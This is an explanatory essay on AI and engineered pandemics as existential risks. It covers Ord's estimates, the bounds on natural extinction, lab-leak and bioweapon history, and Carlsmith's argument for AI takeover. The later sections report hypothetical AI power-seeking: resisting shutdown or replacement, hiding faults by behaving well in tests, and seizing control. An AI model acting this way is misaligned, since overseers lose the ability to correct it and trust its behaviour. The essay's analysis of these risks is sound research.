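# Artificial intelligence and biotechnology as man-made existential risks

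## What existential risk means and where AI and biotechnology are ranked

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. An existential risk is the probability that a stated cause will produce such an event within a stated period. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the concept in *Existential Risks* (2002) and surveyed the dangers that might fit it. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford moral philosopher Toby Ord estimated the risk from each main danger over the next hundred years. He ranked advanced artificial intelligence highest. Among the other dangers he could name, he ranked engineered pandemics next, meaning pandemics that begin with the accidental or deliberate release of a pathogen that people made or modified. He put nuclear war far below both.

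### Existential and global catastrophes

Bostrom classified risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by severity (endurable or terminal). Having a car stolen is personal and endurable, while dying in a car crash is personal and terminal. At the local level, a recession in one country is endurable and a genocide is terminal. Thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable, because people can recover from it or find ways to cope. Bostrom called a risk existential only if it was both global and terminal, with an outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He counted a world war with conventional weapons, and even a Nazi-style regime that lasted a decade, as endurable because humanity could eventually recover.

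Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe is shorter, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Aird, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, lists the three forms Ord has in mind: extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors never recover, and a dystopia that nobody can ever undo. In an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord explained that he dates the catastrophe to the point of no return, not to the deaths. For an asteroid, that is the last day somebody could have launched a mission to deflect it or started to stockpile enough food.

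A global catastrophe is a disaster of worldwide scale. The term can include disasters that end in extinction, but when contrasted with an existential catastrophe, it means a disaster that humanity survives and can recover from. Researchers disagree on how much damage qualifies. In *Extinction of the human species*, a peer-reviewed survey of the field from 2025, ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one threshold of ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage, and another of a tenth of the world's population, now about 800 million people. Covid-19 falls between the two. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord put its death toll at more than 25 million and said it was not an existential risk.

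*Calamity Theory*, in the chapter *Endgame Philosophy*, criticizes Bostrom's definition for setting an "incredibly and unnecessarily high" bar, which gives less importance to disasters that cause mass suffering but not extinction. Others object to the word "potential". ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Cremer and Kemp argue that Bostrom's idea of a desirable future draws heavily on transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits, and that most people alive today would probably not share it. The dispute matters little for disasters that kill everyone, but it matters a good deal for AI because part of the estimated risk is of a future in which people survive but are not in control.

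### Natural and man-made dangers

Natural risks, such as those from asteroids and supervolcanoes, would exist whatever people did, while man-made risks exist because of human activity. Ord separates the two for a practical reason. Humans have survived some 2,000 centuries of impacts and eruptions, which is good evidence that the natural risk per century is low, but there is no such record for a technology a few decades old. He excludes even naturally arising pandemics from the natural group, because modern travel and other human activity have changed how diseases start and spread.

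Bostrom dates the first man-made existential risk to the first atomic test, before which there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts it as a risk because people have to act on what they know at the time. Ord's numbers are also probabilities in this sense, since they are degrees of belief rather than frequencies calculated by counting cases.

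A technology can cause a disaster on this scale through accident, misuse or misalignment. In an accident, people who intend no harm lose control of something dangerous, as when a pathogen escapes from a laboratory. Misuse is deliberate, as when a state builds a biological weapon or a cult tries to kill everyone. Misalignment applies only to AI, and means that a system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Bostrom gives the example of a superintelligent machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and does so by turning all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, which kills the person who asked.

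Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he attributes little of the biological risk to research that makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, because the resulting pathogens are only somewhat worse than their wild relatives and would still have great difficulty killing everyone. He is more concerned about weapons. Weapon-makers can design pathogens to kill, whereas evolution favours killing the host only if that helps the pathogen spread. Armies have the resources for this work, but groups that want to kill everyone have far fewer.

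The risks from AI and biotechnology can also overlap. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes three ways AI might lead to a global catastrophe in the broad sense: through more powerful warfare or military escalation, through faster progress in other sciences such as biology, and through loss of control over a system with superhuman abilities. A terrorist who used a chatbot to help design a pathogen would be misusing both technologies. Ord discussed that case under pandemics in his 2024 talk, but it could equally be classed under AI.

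### Ord's estimates

Ord gave these figures in *The Precipice* for the hundred years from 2020. The percentages are conversions of his odds.

| Danger | Ord's estimate | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen man-made risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other man-made risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
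| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| All natural risks together | about 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Total | 1 in 6 | 17% |

AI alone makes up 60% of the total (10 divided by 16.7), and engineered pandemics another 20%. These shares are slightly high because the rows add up to 19%, not 17%. Part of the gap is due to overlap. If the dangers are independent, the chance that at least one strikes is just under 18%, and rounding accounts for the rest of the gap. AI's share of the plain sum of the rows is 53%.

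The two vague rows are "other man-made risks" and unforeseen risks. The first includes nanotechnology, lasting dystopias, radical scientific experiments, hostile aliens and microbes brought back from other planets. Together the two rows come to 5.3%, more than engineered pandemics and over fifty times the figure for nuclear war, so biotechnology ranks second only among dangers that are named and listed separately. Aird found these entries surprisingly high.

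Ord warns in his caption that each figure "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". That puts the risk from AI between 1 in 30 and 3 in 10, and the risk from engineered pandemics between 1 in 90 and 1 in 10. These ranges overlap, so their order could be reversed. Both are entirely above the range for nuclear war, which has an upper limit of about 1 in 330.

Aird doubts that anyone can know such risks to within a factor of three, and points out that an estimate can be too high by more than it can be too low. A risk put at 1 in 10 could really be a hundred times smaller, but not a hundred times larger. Ord allowed for more uncertainty in conversation than in the caption. He told Wiblin and colleagues that someone who put the AI risk at 2% would not be far from his own view, because in so uncertain a field it takes little evidence to change an estimate by a factor of five. At 2%, AI would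 rank below engineered pandemics.

He also kept these numbers separate from the science in the rest of the book. Where experts have a figure, such as the chance that a large asteroid will hit the Earth, he reports it. The numbers in the table are his personal judgements. He published them because he thought it almost irresponsible to call a risk serious and leave readers to guess whether he meant one in ten or one in a million. ÓhÉigeartaigh finds it reasonable to treat these estimates as containing "some element of guesswork", which seems fair.

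### What the AI figure covers

The most important row, "unaligned AI", is also the least clear. Aird distinguishes several things the term might mean. A system might not try to do what its operators want, or it might try but make a catastrophic mistake. It might faithfully serve a malicious operator, or pursue values that people believe they hold but would reject on reflection. It might also do its job but, as a side effect, upset something like the balance between nuclear powers.

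Ord writes mostly about an AI system seizing control. He also mentions, as "other threats", deliberate misuse of powerful AI and people gradually handing over more power to AI systems, which other writers call gradual disempowerment. Aird could not tell whether Ord included these threats in his 1 in 10 estimate, left them out as negligible, or left them out even though they matter. Leaving them out as negligible would be odd, since his table includes exploding stars at one in a billion. If he left out threats that matter, his estimate for AI as a whole would be above 1 in 10.

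In the interview, Ord described the 10% as the product of two guesses: a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that, if they do, they fail to stay in charge of their future. A takeover fits that description, and the slow slide arguably does too. A dictator with an obedient AI does not fit it well, because a human would still be in charge.

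Ord went on to say, "I'm not claiming that AI is an extinction risk." He thought a system that had gone badly wrong might still keep people alive under its control, perhaps because they would be the most interesting thing within its reach. He counts that as an existential catastrophe. ÓhÉigeartaigh, however, gives the 1 in 10 as a likelihood of extinction, and Wiblin introduced the table as a list of chances of human extinction when he read it aloud to Ord in the same interview. Ord's probability that AI will kill everyone must be lower than 1 in 10, but the table doesn't give it.

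### Ord's review of 2024

In his 2024 talk, Ord revisited four of the rows but gave no new numbers, because the old ones were round and none of the risks had changed enough to alter them. He said climate risk had fallen, partly because the world is no longer on the worst emissions path and partly because climate scientists had narrowed their estimates of how strongly temperature responds to carbon dioxide. He said nuclear risk had risen after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, with the last US–Russian arms treaty due to lapse in 2026 and funding for arms reduction work collapsing.

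He called the picture on pandemics mixed. Several Covid vaccines were ready within a year, when experts had expected them to take at least two, and he saw promise in cleaner indoor air and in sequencing methods that can detect unknown pathogens. But health agencies had performed worse than he expected, Britain and America had spent little on preparing for the next pandemic, and research that makes pathogens more dangerous had continued much as before. He also expected language models to enable more people to engineer a pathogen, unless developers removed that capability from the models.

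Ord's assessment of AI was also mixed. Racing between the largest technology companies had made matters worse, while new attention from governments had helped. The technology had also changed, in ways both good and bad. When Ord wrote the book, the leading systems were trained to win games and had no information about human values. Language models were trained on an enormous amount of text about what people value, and they were not inherently agents, meaning systems that act on their own to pursue goals. Ord found this somewhat reassuring, although he expected people to build agents out of them. People have since done so, which makes this the most dated part of his review.

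### The 2023 statement on AI

The best-known endorsement of anything like Ord's ranking is a one-sentence statement, which Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced on 30 May. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Some professors who study pandemics, nuclear technology and climate change also signed, but nobody from Meta's leadership did.

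Signing the sentence commits someone to less than endorsing Ord's table would. The sentence gives no probability or date, and it lists AI alongside nuclear war, although Ord rates the risk from AI a hundred times higher. It also mentions pandemics in general, not engineered ones specifically. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the preamble said the statement was meant to open up discussion of severe risks that people found hard to raise. The list of names is good evidence that many leading researchers and executives take the danger seriously, but it is no evidence that they agree on its size.

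### What an estimate has to specify

A probability of "existential risk" means little unless its author specifies the endpoint, the time horizon and how the risk is spread over that horizon. The confusion over Ord's AI figure shows how much the choice of endpoint can matter. Bostrom thought it misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%, but he gave no time horizon, so his figure cannot be compared with Ord's. A one-in-six risk over a century would be about 0.18% a year if it were spread evenly, but Ord thinks it is far from even. He said in 2020 that he did not really think the two largest dangers could strike in the following year.

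The third is an assumption about safeguards. Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 accounts for the efforts he expects people to make as the dangers become obvious. He puts the risk about twice as high if people mostly keep ignoring them. So two people can agree on how dangerous a technology is but give different estimates because one has more confidence that governments will respond.

For the century from 2020, given the precautions he expects, Ord ranks loss of control to AI as the most likely cause of a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. Engineered pandemics come next among the named causes, and he ranks both far above nuclear war and any natural risk. Koehler noticed in the interview that Ord's estimates rise with the novelty of the danger, and Ord agreed that the connection is strong. New dangers lack the track record that keeps estimates for older ones low. The highest estimates therefore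 partly reflect ignorance, and Ord accepted that a small amount of evidence could shift them more than any others.

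## What the historical record shows about natural and man-made dangers

Ord infers from humanity's survival over 2,000 centuries that the natural risk of extinction is low. As he explained to Wiblin and colleagues, if natural causes had a 1% chance of ending humanity each century, the chance of surviving all 2,000 would be almost nil (0.99 multiplied by itself 2,000 times is about 1 in 500 million). The true risk must therefore be well below 1% per century. This argument covers every natural danger that humans have lived with, including any that scientists have yet to discover, so it doesn't require a list of them.

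### The upper bound on natural risk

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) worked the argument out in detail in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. They assumed that natural causes have the same small probability, m, of ending humanity in any given year. The chance of surviving T years is then (1 − m)^T, which is very nearly exp(−mT) when m is small. They set T at 200,000 because fossils of anatomically modern humans go back about that many years, and asked how high m could be before human survival for that long became too improbable to believe.

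They set two upper bounds on m, the yearly extinction rate. At the first, humans would have had only a one-in-a-million chance of lasting this long. If exp(−200,000m) is 0.000001, then 200,000m is 13.8 and m is 0.000069, or about 1 in 14,000 a year. They are nearly certain that the real rate is lower. At the second, humans would have had a 10% chance of lasting this long, so 200,000m is 2.3 and m is 0.0000115, or 1 in 87,000 a year. They have modest confidence that the real rate is below this too. A rate of 1 in 87,000 a year comes to about 1 in 870, or 0.12%, over a century.

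The 10% is the chance that humanity would survive 200,000 years if the annual extinction rate were 1 in 87,000. It is not the chance that the rate is that high, so someone who already had strong reasons to expect a high rate could still expect one after seeing the record.

A longer record gives a tighter bound. The century figures below are conversions of the 10% bound.

| Start of the record | Years | One-in-a-million bound, per year | 10% bound, per year | 10% bound, per century |
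|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans (Ethiopian fossils) | 200,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 870 |
| Modern humans (Moroccan fossils) | 315,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 1,400 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 43,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 2,600 |
| First members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 8,700 |

Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 per century for all natural risks is close to the figure in the last row. The 200,000-year record alone would not support an estimate that low.

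### Checks against other species

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that similar species don't die out faster than the bound allows, as we would expect if it were badly wrong. The highest estimate they cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance that a typical species dies out in any year. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The median lifespan of human-like species is 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record.

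All of these rates are well below the 200,000-year bound of 1 in 87,000, but the highest mammal estimate is above the two-million-year bound of 1 in 870,000. The two-million-year bound is also based on the survival of a genus rather than a single species, and every other species of *Homo* is extinct. The 200,000-year bound is therefore safer to rely on.

They also compared the bound with the frequency of the disasters themselves. Asteroids at least five kilometres across strike about once in six million years, and mass extinctions have come about once in 30 million. Volcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres are more frequent, with one every 17,000 years by one estimate. That rate would exceed the 1 in 87,000 bound if each eruption killed everybody, but evidently they do not. The most severe eruption of the past two million years came 74,000 years ago, yet people in South Africa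 thrived before and after it, and most great apes show no sign of a population crash at the time.

### The survivor's view

Some researchers have argued that humanity's record of survival is misleading, because if humans had died out 50,000 years ago, nobody would be here to study it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) claimed that people who estimate risks from past frequencies will systematically underestimate any catastrophe that leaves no observers. In one of its examples, an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in each period and a 90% chance of killing everyone if it does. Any survivors would probably find eruptions in only one in eleven past periods, so an estimate based on their record would be too low by a factor of 5.5.

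Snyder-Beattie and colleagues built the objection into their model by adding a step that humans have to reach before they can study their own past, such as language or science. They tried different assumptions about how long this step takes. In the simplest version, it has a constant chance of happening each year. Even if that chance is so small that the expected wait is billions of years, the 10% bound less than doubles, and the one-in-a-million bound rises by about a fifth. This is because when extinction usually comes early, the few species that develop science must do so early too. If species like ours typically lasted 1,000 years, those that developed science would look back on a past of about 1,000 years, not 200,000.

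The bound fails if science always takes almost exactly 200,000 years to develop, with no real chance of arriving sooner. Everyone able to ask the question would then have a survival record that long, however dangerous the world was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. Modern behaviour such as making art became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but some communities in Africa had art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago. A process whose timing varied by more than 100,000 years between human groups could probably have happened faster.

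Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the record needs no correction. A Martian whose existence does not depend on anything that happens on Earth would see that humans have lasted 200,000 years and conclude that their natural risk is low. A human has the same evidence and should reach the same conclusion, even though no human could have observed human extinction. In the volcano example, the survivors' history understates the rate of eruptions for any given level of danger, but their long survival is also evidence that the danger is low, and the two effects cancel out.

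Thomas also identifies the error in the corrected formula, which takes for granted that humans lasted long enough to do science and counts only the further evidence from the 200,000 years. Lasting that long is part of the evidence for a low risk. Once Thomas includes it, the corrected formula becomes the original one multiplied by a constant, and both bounds return to their original values. That seems right to me as a point about evidence, but it makes little difference here because the simplest correction moves the bounds by less than a factor of two.

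### Why the bound stops at new technology

The bound applies only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history, so it doesn't cover new technologies. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, and with T at 81 the same formula gives a 10% bound of about 1 in 36 a year. That level of risk would make extinction more than 90% likely within a century, so the bound rules out almost nothing. For genetic engineering, which began in the early 1970s, the bound is about 1 in 24 a year. Such a short record is compatible with Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 per century for engineered pandemics, but also with a risk many times higher or a thousand times lower. Even these weak bounds assume a constant risk, which is hard to believe of a technology that keeps getting cheaper and more powerful.

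Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that man-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, though they admit that this conclusion is far more speculative than their estimate of natural risk. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand ended humanity, the risk of extinction from nuclear war in 1962 would have been more than four times their upper bound for natural extinction, which is one in 14,000 a year. Kennedy's odds were an impression and the one in a thousand is a supposition, so the example doesn't measure the danger, but it shows that nuclear weapons could be more dangerous than nature even if very few nuclear wars would end humanity.

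The bound also doesn't strictly cover wild diseases that modern travel helps to spread. But if such a disease had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year, modern conditions would have raised the risk to at least 14 times the natural bound.

### Laboratory escapes

Biology has a record of man-made accidents, most of them small. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a count of 309 laboratory infections and escapes from 2000 to 2021, of which eight were fatal and 69% were caused by staff errors in procedure. According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, US laboratories filed 639 release reports between 2004 and 2010. Eleven involved an infection, and none of those infections was fatal or spread to anyone else. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier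 and colleagues, 2025) counted 71 exposure incidents in one year, affecting 132 people.

These counts measure different things, and all of them probably miss cases. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* reviews the earlier lists and finds that none is complete, partly because the underlying case studies rely on laboratories to report their own incidents.

The consequences of an escape depend heavily on the pathogen. The SARS virus escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and China six times in 2003 and 2004. Only one of those escapes started a chain of infection, which killed the mother of an infected student before quarantine stopped it. In 1977, by contrast, an influenza strain almost identical to ones from around 1950 reappeared in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world. Flu viruses change quickly, so a strain that had barely changed in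 27 years had most likely been in a freezer, and many researchers now suspect a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. The strain happened to cause mostly mild illness, and many older people were already immune.

Investigators often cannot settle what happened in a suspected laboratory leak. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, became the last known person to die of smallpox. UnHerd (2020) reports that the virus escaped from a research laboratory through a service duct, but OpenMind's *the murky history of lab leaks* describes doubts about that account that arose after the head of the laboratory had died and the university had escaped blame. Investigators did find the cause in 2007, when foot-and-mouth virus escaped through a badly maintained pipe at Pirbright in Surrey. Officials renewed the laboratory's licence after repairs, but the virus leaked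 again two weeks later.

It is also too early to count a recent death as a laboratory escape. A worker at a plague research institute in Irkutsk, Siberia, died of severe pneumonia on 2 October 2026. Russia told the World Health Organization that the city had no plague cases and that tests on her contacts were negative, but The Korea Times' *Russia tells WHO there are no plague cases in Siberian city* (2026) adds that it was unclear whether anyone had tested the worker herself. According to NDTV's *No Plague Cases After Lab Worker Dies Of Severe Pneumonia*, the organisation has asked Russia for more information and says that nobody has confirmed a case of plague.

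The origin of Covid-19 is also unresolved, and matters far more. Hart, in *The Lab-Leak Memos*, a partisan newsletter that favours the laboratory explanation, quotes a US intelligence memo from January 2025. The CIA had joined the FBI and the Department of Energy in thinking a research-related incident more likely, though with low confidence. Four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council still favoured natural contact with an animal. The White House has since backed the laboratory explanation, but Al Jazeera's *The White House reveals new leads on the spread of the coronavirus* (2026) notes that it did so without new scientific findings. Nearly all the US agencies judged that nobody had engineered the virus. If it came from a laboratory, an accident has already caused a global catastrophe by some definitions. Otherwise, the 1977 influenza is the only likely case of a pandemic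 that began with human error.

### Weapons programmes and attacks

Weapons programmes, unlike accidents, involve an intent to kill. Japan used plague against China in the Second World War. Wiblin and colleagues, drawing on Ord's book, report that a treaty against biological weapons inspired the Japanese programme, because planners reasoned that weapons worth banning must work well.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a large secret weapons programme under the cover of vaccine research. The newsletter writer alexwasburne, in *The Irkutsk Plague*, attributes this to fear that the Americans were cheating. Western intelligence services understood the extent of the programme only after a leading scientist defected in 1989, according to The Sunday Post's *letting the genome out of the bottle*. The Soviet case is good evidence that a capable state can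 hide a banned programme for years, but weaker evidence that a state would use the weapons, since a government normally wants its own people to survive a war.

The programme's best-known victims were Soviet citizens. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk after workers failed to replace a filter, and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and President Yeltsin admitted the truth only thirteen years later. Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, so the deaths were limited to people exposed to the release. The same mistake with a contagious pathogen could have caused a much wider outbreak.

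Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, came closer to wanting mass death for its own sake. It had money and scientifically trained members, and in the early 1990s it attempted several biological attacks in and around Tokyo, none of which caused a confirmed illness. The cult then turned to nerve gas, and in 1995 it killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway. Its earlier failures suggest that money and murderous intent were not enough for a successful biological attack at the time. But this is only one group, and its lack of skill is less reassuring if the necessary skills become easier to acquire.

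The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. If it was right, he had the competence that Aum lacked but apparently did not want to kill as many people as possible. No known attacker has had both the cult's aims and a state's abilities. With so few cases, it is hard to know how much of this is due to real obstacles and how much to luck.

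### AI and the search for a comparison

AI has no record of this kind. AI systems have behaved in unintended ways in tests and in use, but none has caused a global catastrophe, and humans have never lived alongside anything more capable than humanity as a whole. The length of our exposure to that danger, T, is therefore zero. Since exp(−m × 0) equals 1 for any m, the survival record gives no information about the size of the risk, so people rely on comparisons instead.

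One precedent for AI risk is the displacement of one species by another. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that humans, unlike blackbirds and orangutans, control their own future because they are intelligent and can communicate and work together. A more intelligent system might take that position from them. The history of *Homo* offers some support, since Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think our lineage probably drove some of its relatives to extinction. If so, a species can lose out to a more capable one without anybody planning it.

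The extinction of the Neanderthals is a poor guide to how likely AI is to displace humans. People design AI systems, train them and decide where to use them, whereas Neanderthals had no such control over modern humans. Evolution also shaped both species to compete for food and territory, while an AI system has such drives only if its training or its task gives rise to them. On the other hand, software can copy itself in minutes, which a species cannot do. Orangutans are a closer match for Ord's fear that humanity will lose control of its future, because they are still alive but depend on human decisions.

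Sceptics compare AI with earlier technology scares that came to nothing, such as the fear that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. In the mid-1970s biologists paused some genetic engineering experiments for fear of creating new diseases, but no such outbreaks followed. These cases are a good reason to be wary of alarm, even from experts. But physicists could calculate whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and nobody has an equivalent calculation for AI. The biologists also took precautions, so the absence of outbreaks does not show what would have happened without them.

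Experts have also underestimated how soon new technologies would arrive. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility", but within four years he was running the first reactor. Two years before he achieved powered flight, Wilbur Wright thought it was at least fifty years away.

It would take many false alarms to cast much doubt on an estimate like Ord's. Suppose each of several new technologies had a 1 in 10 chance of ending in catastrophe. By the 10% standard that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used for natural risks, that figure would become implausible only after 22 harmless outcomes in a row (0.9 to the power of 22 is just under 0.1), and few people could name 22 technologies that serious researchers once thought so dangerous.

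## The arguments that advanced AI could cause catastrophe

AI has no track record of causing catastrophe, so the case for ranking it first rests mainly on argument. The best-developed argument is about loss of control. In this scenario, developers build a system far more capable than people, its goals differ from those the developers intended, gaining power helps it reach those goals, and people fail to stop it. Other arguments concern how fast AI could improve, how competition reduces caution, and who holds power once machines do most of the work.

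### From capability to loss of control

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and the computer scientist Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) gave this argument its familiar form. It often starts from Ord's comparison with other apes, whose future depends on a more intelligent species. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) examined the argument in detail for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It finds the comparison suggestive but far from conclusive, because chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. The physical limits of the brain give a firmer reason to expect machines could overtake people. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second and have to fit inside a skull, whereas computer chips run billions of cycles a second and can fill a warehouse.

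Developers create a modern AI system by running a training process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well. They do not write its goals into it line by line. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can edit those numbers by hand to give a system a chosen goal, or say with certainty how it will act in situations unlike its training.

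*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) describes two ways an AI system can learn a goal its designers did not intend. In specification gaming, the system learns the goal its designers specified, but that goal is not quite what they wanted. OpenAI once rewarded an agent in a boat-racing game for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to go round in circles, crashing repeatedly, instead of finishing the race. In goal misgeneralization, the system learns a goal that matches the intended one throughout training but diverges from it afterwards. Hadshar found plenty of evidence for specification gaming, but only a few examples of misgeneralization, all open to interpretation.

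Carlsmith distinguishes misalignment, in which a system pursues the wrong goal, from incompetence. If a system trying to make money on the stock market buys a share that falls, he counts that as incompetence. He compares misalignment to an employee stealing from the company, and incompetence to an employee giving a bad presentation.

Most misaligned behaviour would not threaten humanity. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electricity grid and, during certain storms, supplies only one of the two towns it should. People might be badly hurt, but the harm would not spread further. The danger would be far greater if the system hacked into other computers to plan its work better, or resisted the engineers who came to replace it.

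According to this argument, capable systems will tend to seek power because it is useful for almost any goal. Russell gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee. It cannot do this if it is switched off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off, even though nobody programmed it to preserve itself. Bostrom, following the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, lists other aims that would help an agent whatever its final goal, such as protecting its goals from change, becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources. This idea is known as instrumental convergence. It applies to systems that make plans and understand their own situation well enough to recognize how power would help them.

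Yann LeCun, another founder of deep learning, rejects this step. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that intelligence does not produce a desire to dominate, and that humans have one because of evolution. This is a good reply to anyone who expects machines to have human instincts, but Russell's robot needs only a task and the ability to plan. A better reason for doubt is that developers may be able to build useful systems with limited goals. Carlsmith points out that a cleaning robot does not have to share its owner's politics, and that a system could shut itself down or ask for guidance whenever it met something its designers had not planned for.

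The last step in the argument is that people fail to correct the problem. Unlike nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but passive, a system seeking power would resist correction. It might behave well in tests and for years afterwards, until openly trying to take power was worth the risk. Many misaligned systems competing with one another could also leave humans with no say, just as chimpanzees have none, though no single human rules them.

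Carlsmith doesn't think such systems would necessarily succeed. They would face the computer security of the time and people with their own AI tools. Another obstacle is that advanced chip factories cost billions of dollars. He expects earlier, smaller failures to prompt recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are far more pessimistic. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that creating superintelligence with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. Scher and colleagues, who work at the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, argue that such systems might kill people deliberately, to stop them building rival AIs, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that don't include human survival. Scher and colleagues also disagree with Carlsmith about how much people can learn from early failures, because they expect the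 hardest problems to appear only in systems so advanced that humanity could not recover from a failure.

### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith broke the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability. Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true, so he can multiply the probabilities without assuming that the premises are independent. The last column shows the running product.

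| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build, at a feasible cost, systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what power would let them do | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Building ones that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
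| 4. Some of the systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first figure is his own forecast of AI progress, which he invites readers to replace with theirs. He has doubts about the second because collections of specialised tools might do most of the work without a system that plans and understands power.

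He found the third premise hardest to judge. He expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power, but developers only need one that doesn't seek power in the situations it will actually meet. Testing should reveal many faults before release, and companies have to worry about lawsuits and public anger. But a system might hide its faults, or a developer might know about them and release it anyway.

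If developers are tempted to use faulty systems, Carlsmith thinks the fourth premise, that these systems cause over a trillion dollars of damage, is more likely than not to hold. That is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, but he sees a very large gap between it and the loss of all human power. He therefore gives the fifth premise, that humans lose all power, only a 40% chance, although he thinks the situation would look dire by then.

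The sixth premise would be false if the systems that took over created a good future, perhaps because very intelligent minds all come to value the right things. Carlsmith doubts that intelligence has this effect, because making an AI more intelligent when it is programmed to lose at chess won't give it the goal of winning.

The result is about 5%, and he would add a percentage point or two for takeovers that do not fit the six premises. He left out catastrophes in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people, so this is not an estimate of all existential risk from AI.

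In May 2022 he raised his total to above 10% without publishing new figures for the premises. Faster progress in AI could not by itself justify a much higher total, because even if the first two premises were certain, the product would be only 9.9% with the other figures unchanged. A much higher estimate therefore requires more pessimism about what happens after people build such systems.

That pessimism makes a large difference. Raising the third premise from 40% to 70% and the fifth from 40% to 60%, with the others unchanged, increases the total from 5.1% to 13.5%. Lowering both to 20% gives 1.3%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, his totals ranged from about 1% to 40%, and he said that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

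The calculation also helps show where Carlsmith disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares. They argue about what would happen if somebody built superintelligence, so the closest figure in Carlsmith's chain is the 9.9%, although his systems need not be superintelligent. Raising the probabilities of his third, fourth and fifth premises to 90% each would increase that figure to 69%. The two sides therefore disagree sharply about whether people could make such systems safe or recover from a failure, and better forecasts of when the systems will arrive would do little to reduce that disagreement.

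### The objection to long chains

Some critics think that splitting a forecast into many steps lowers the final estimate. People dislike giving any single claim a very high probability, so each added premise shrinks the product. Six premises at 80% each give 26%, while ten give 11%. People also find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so they may give the later ones too low a probability. The conclusion could also be true even if one of the premises is false.

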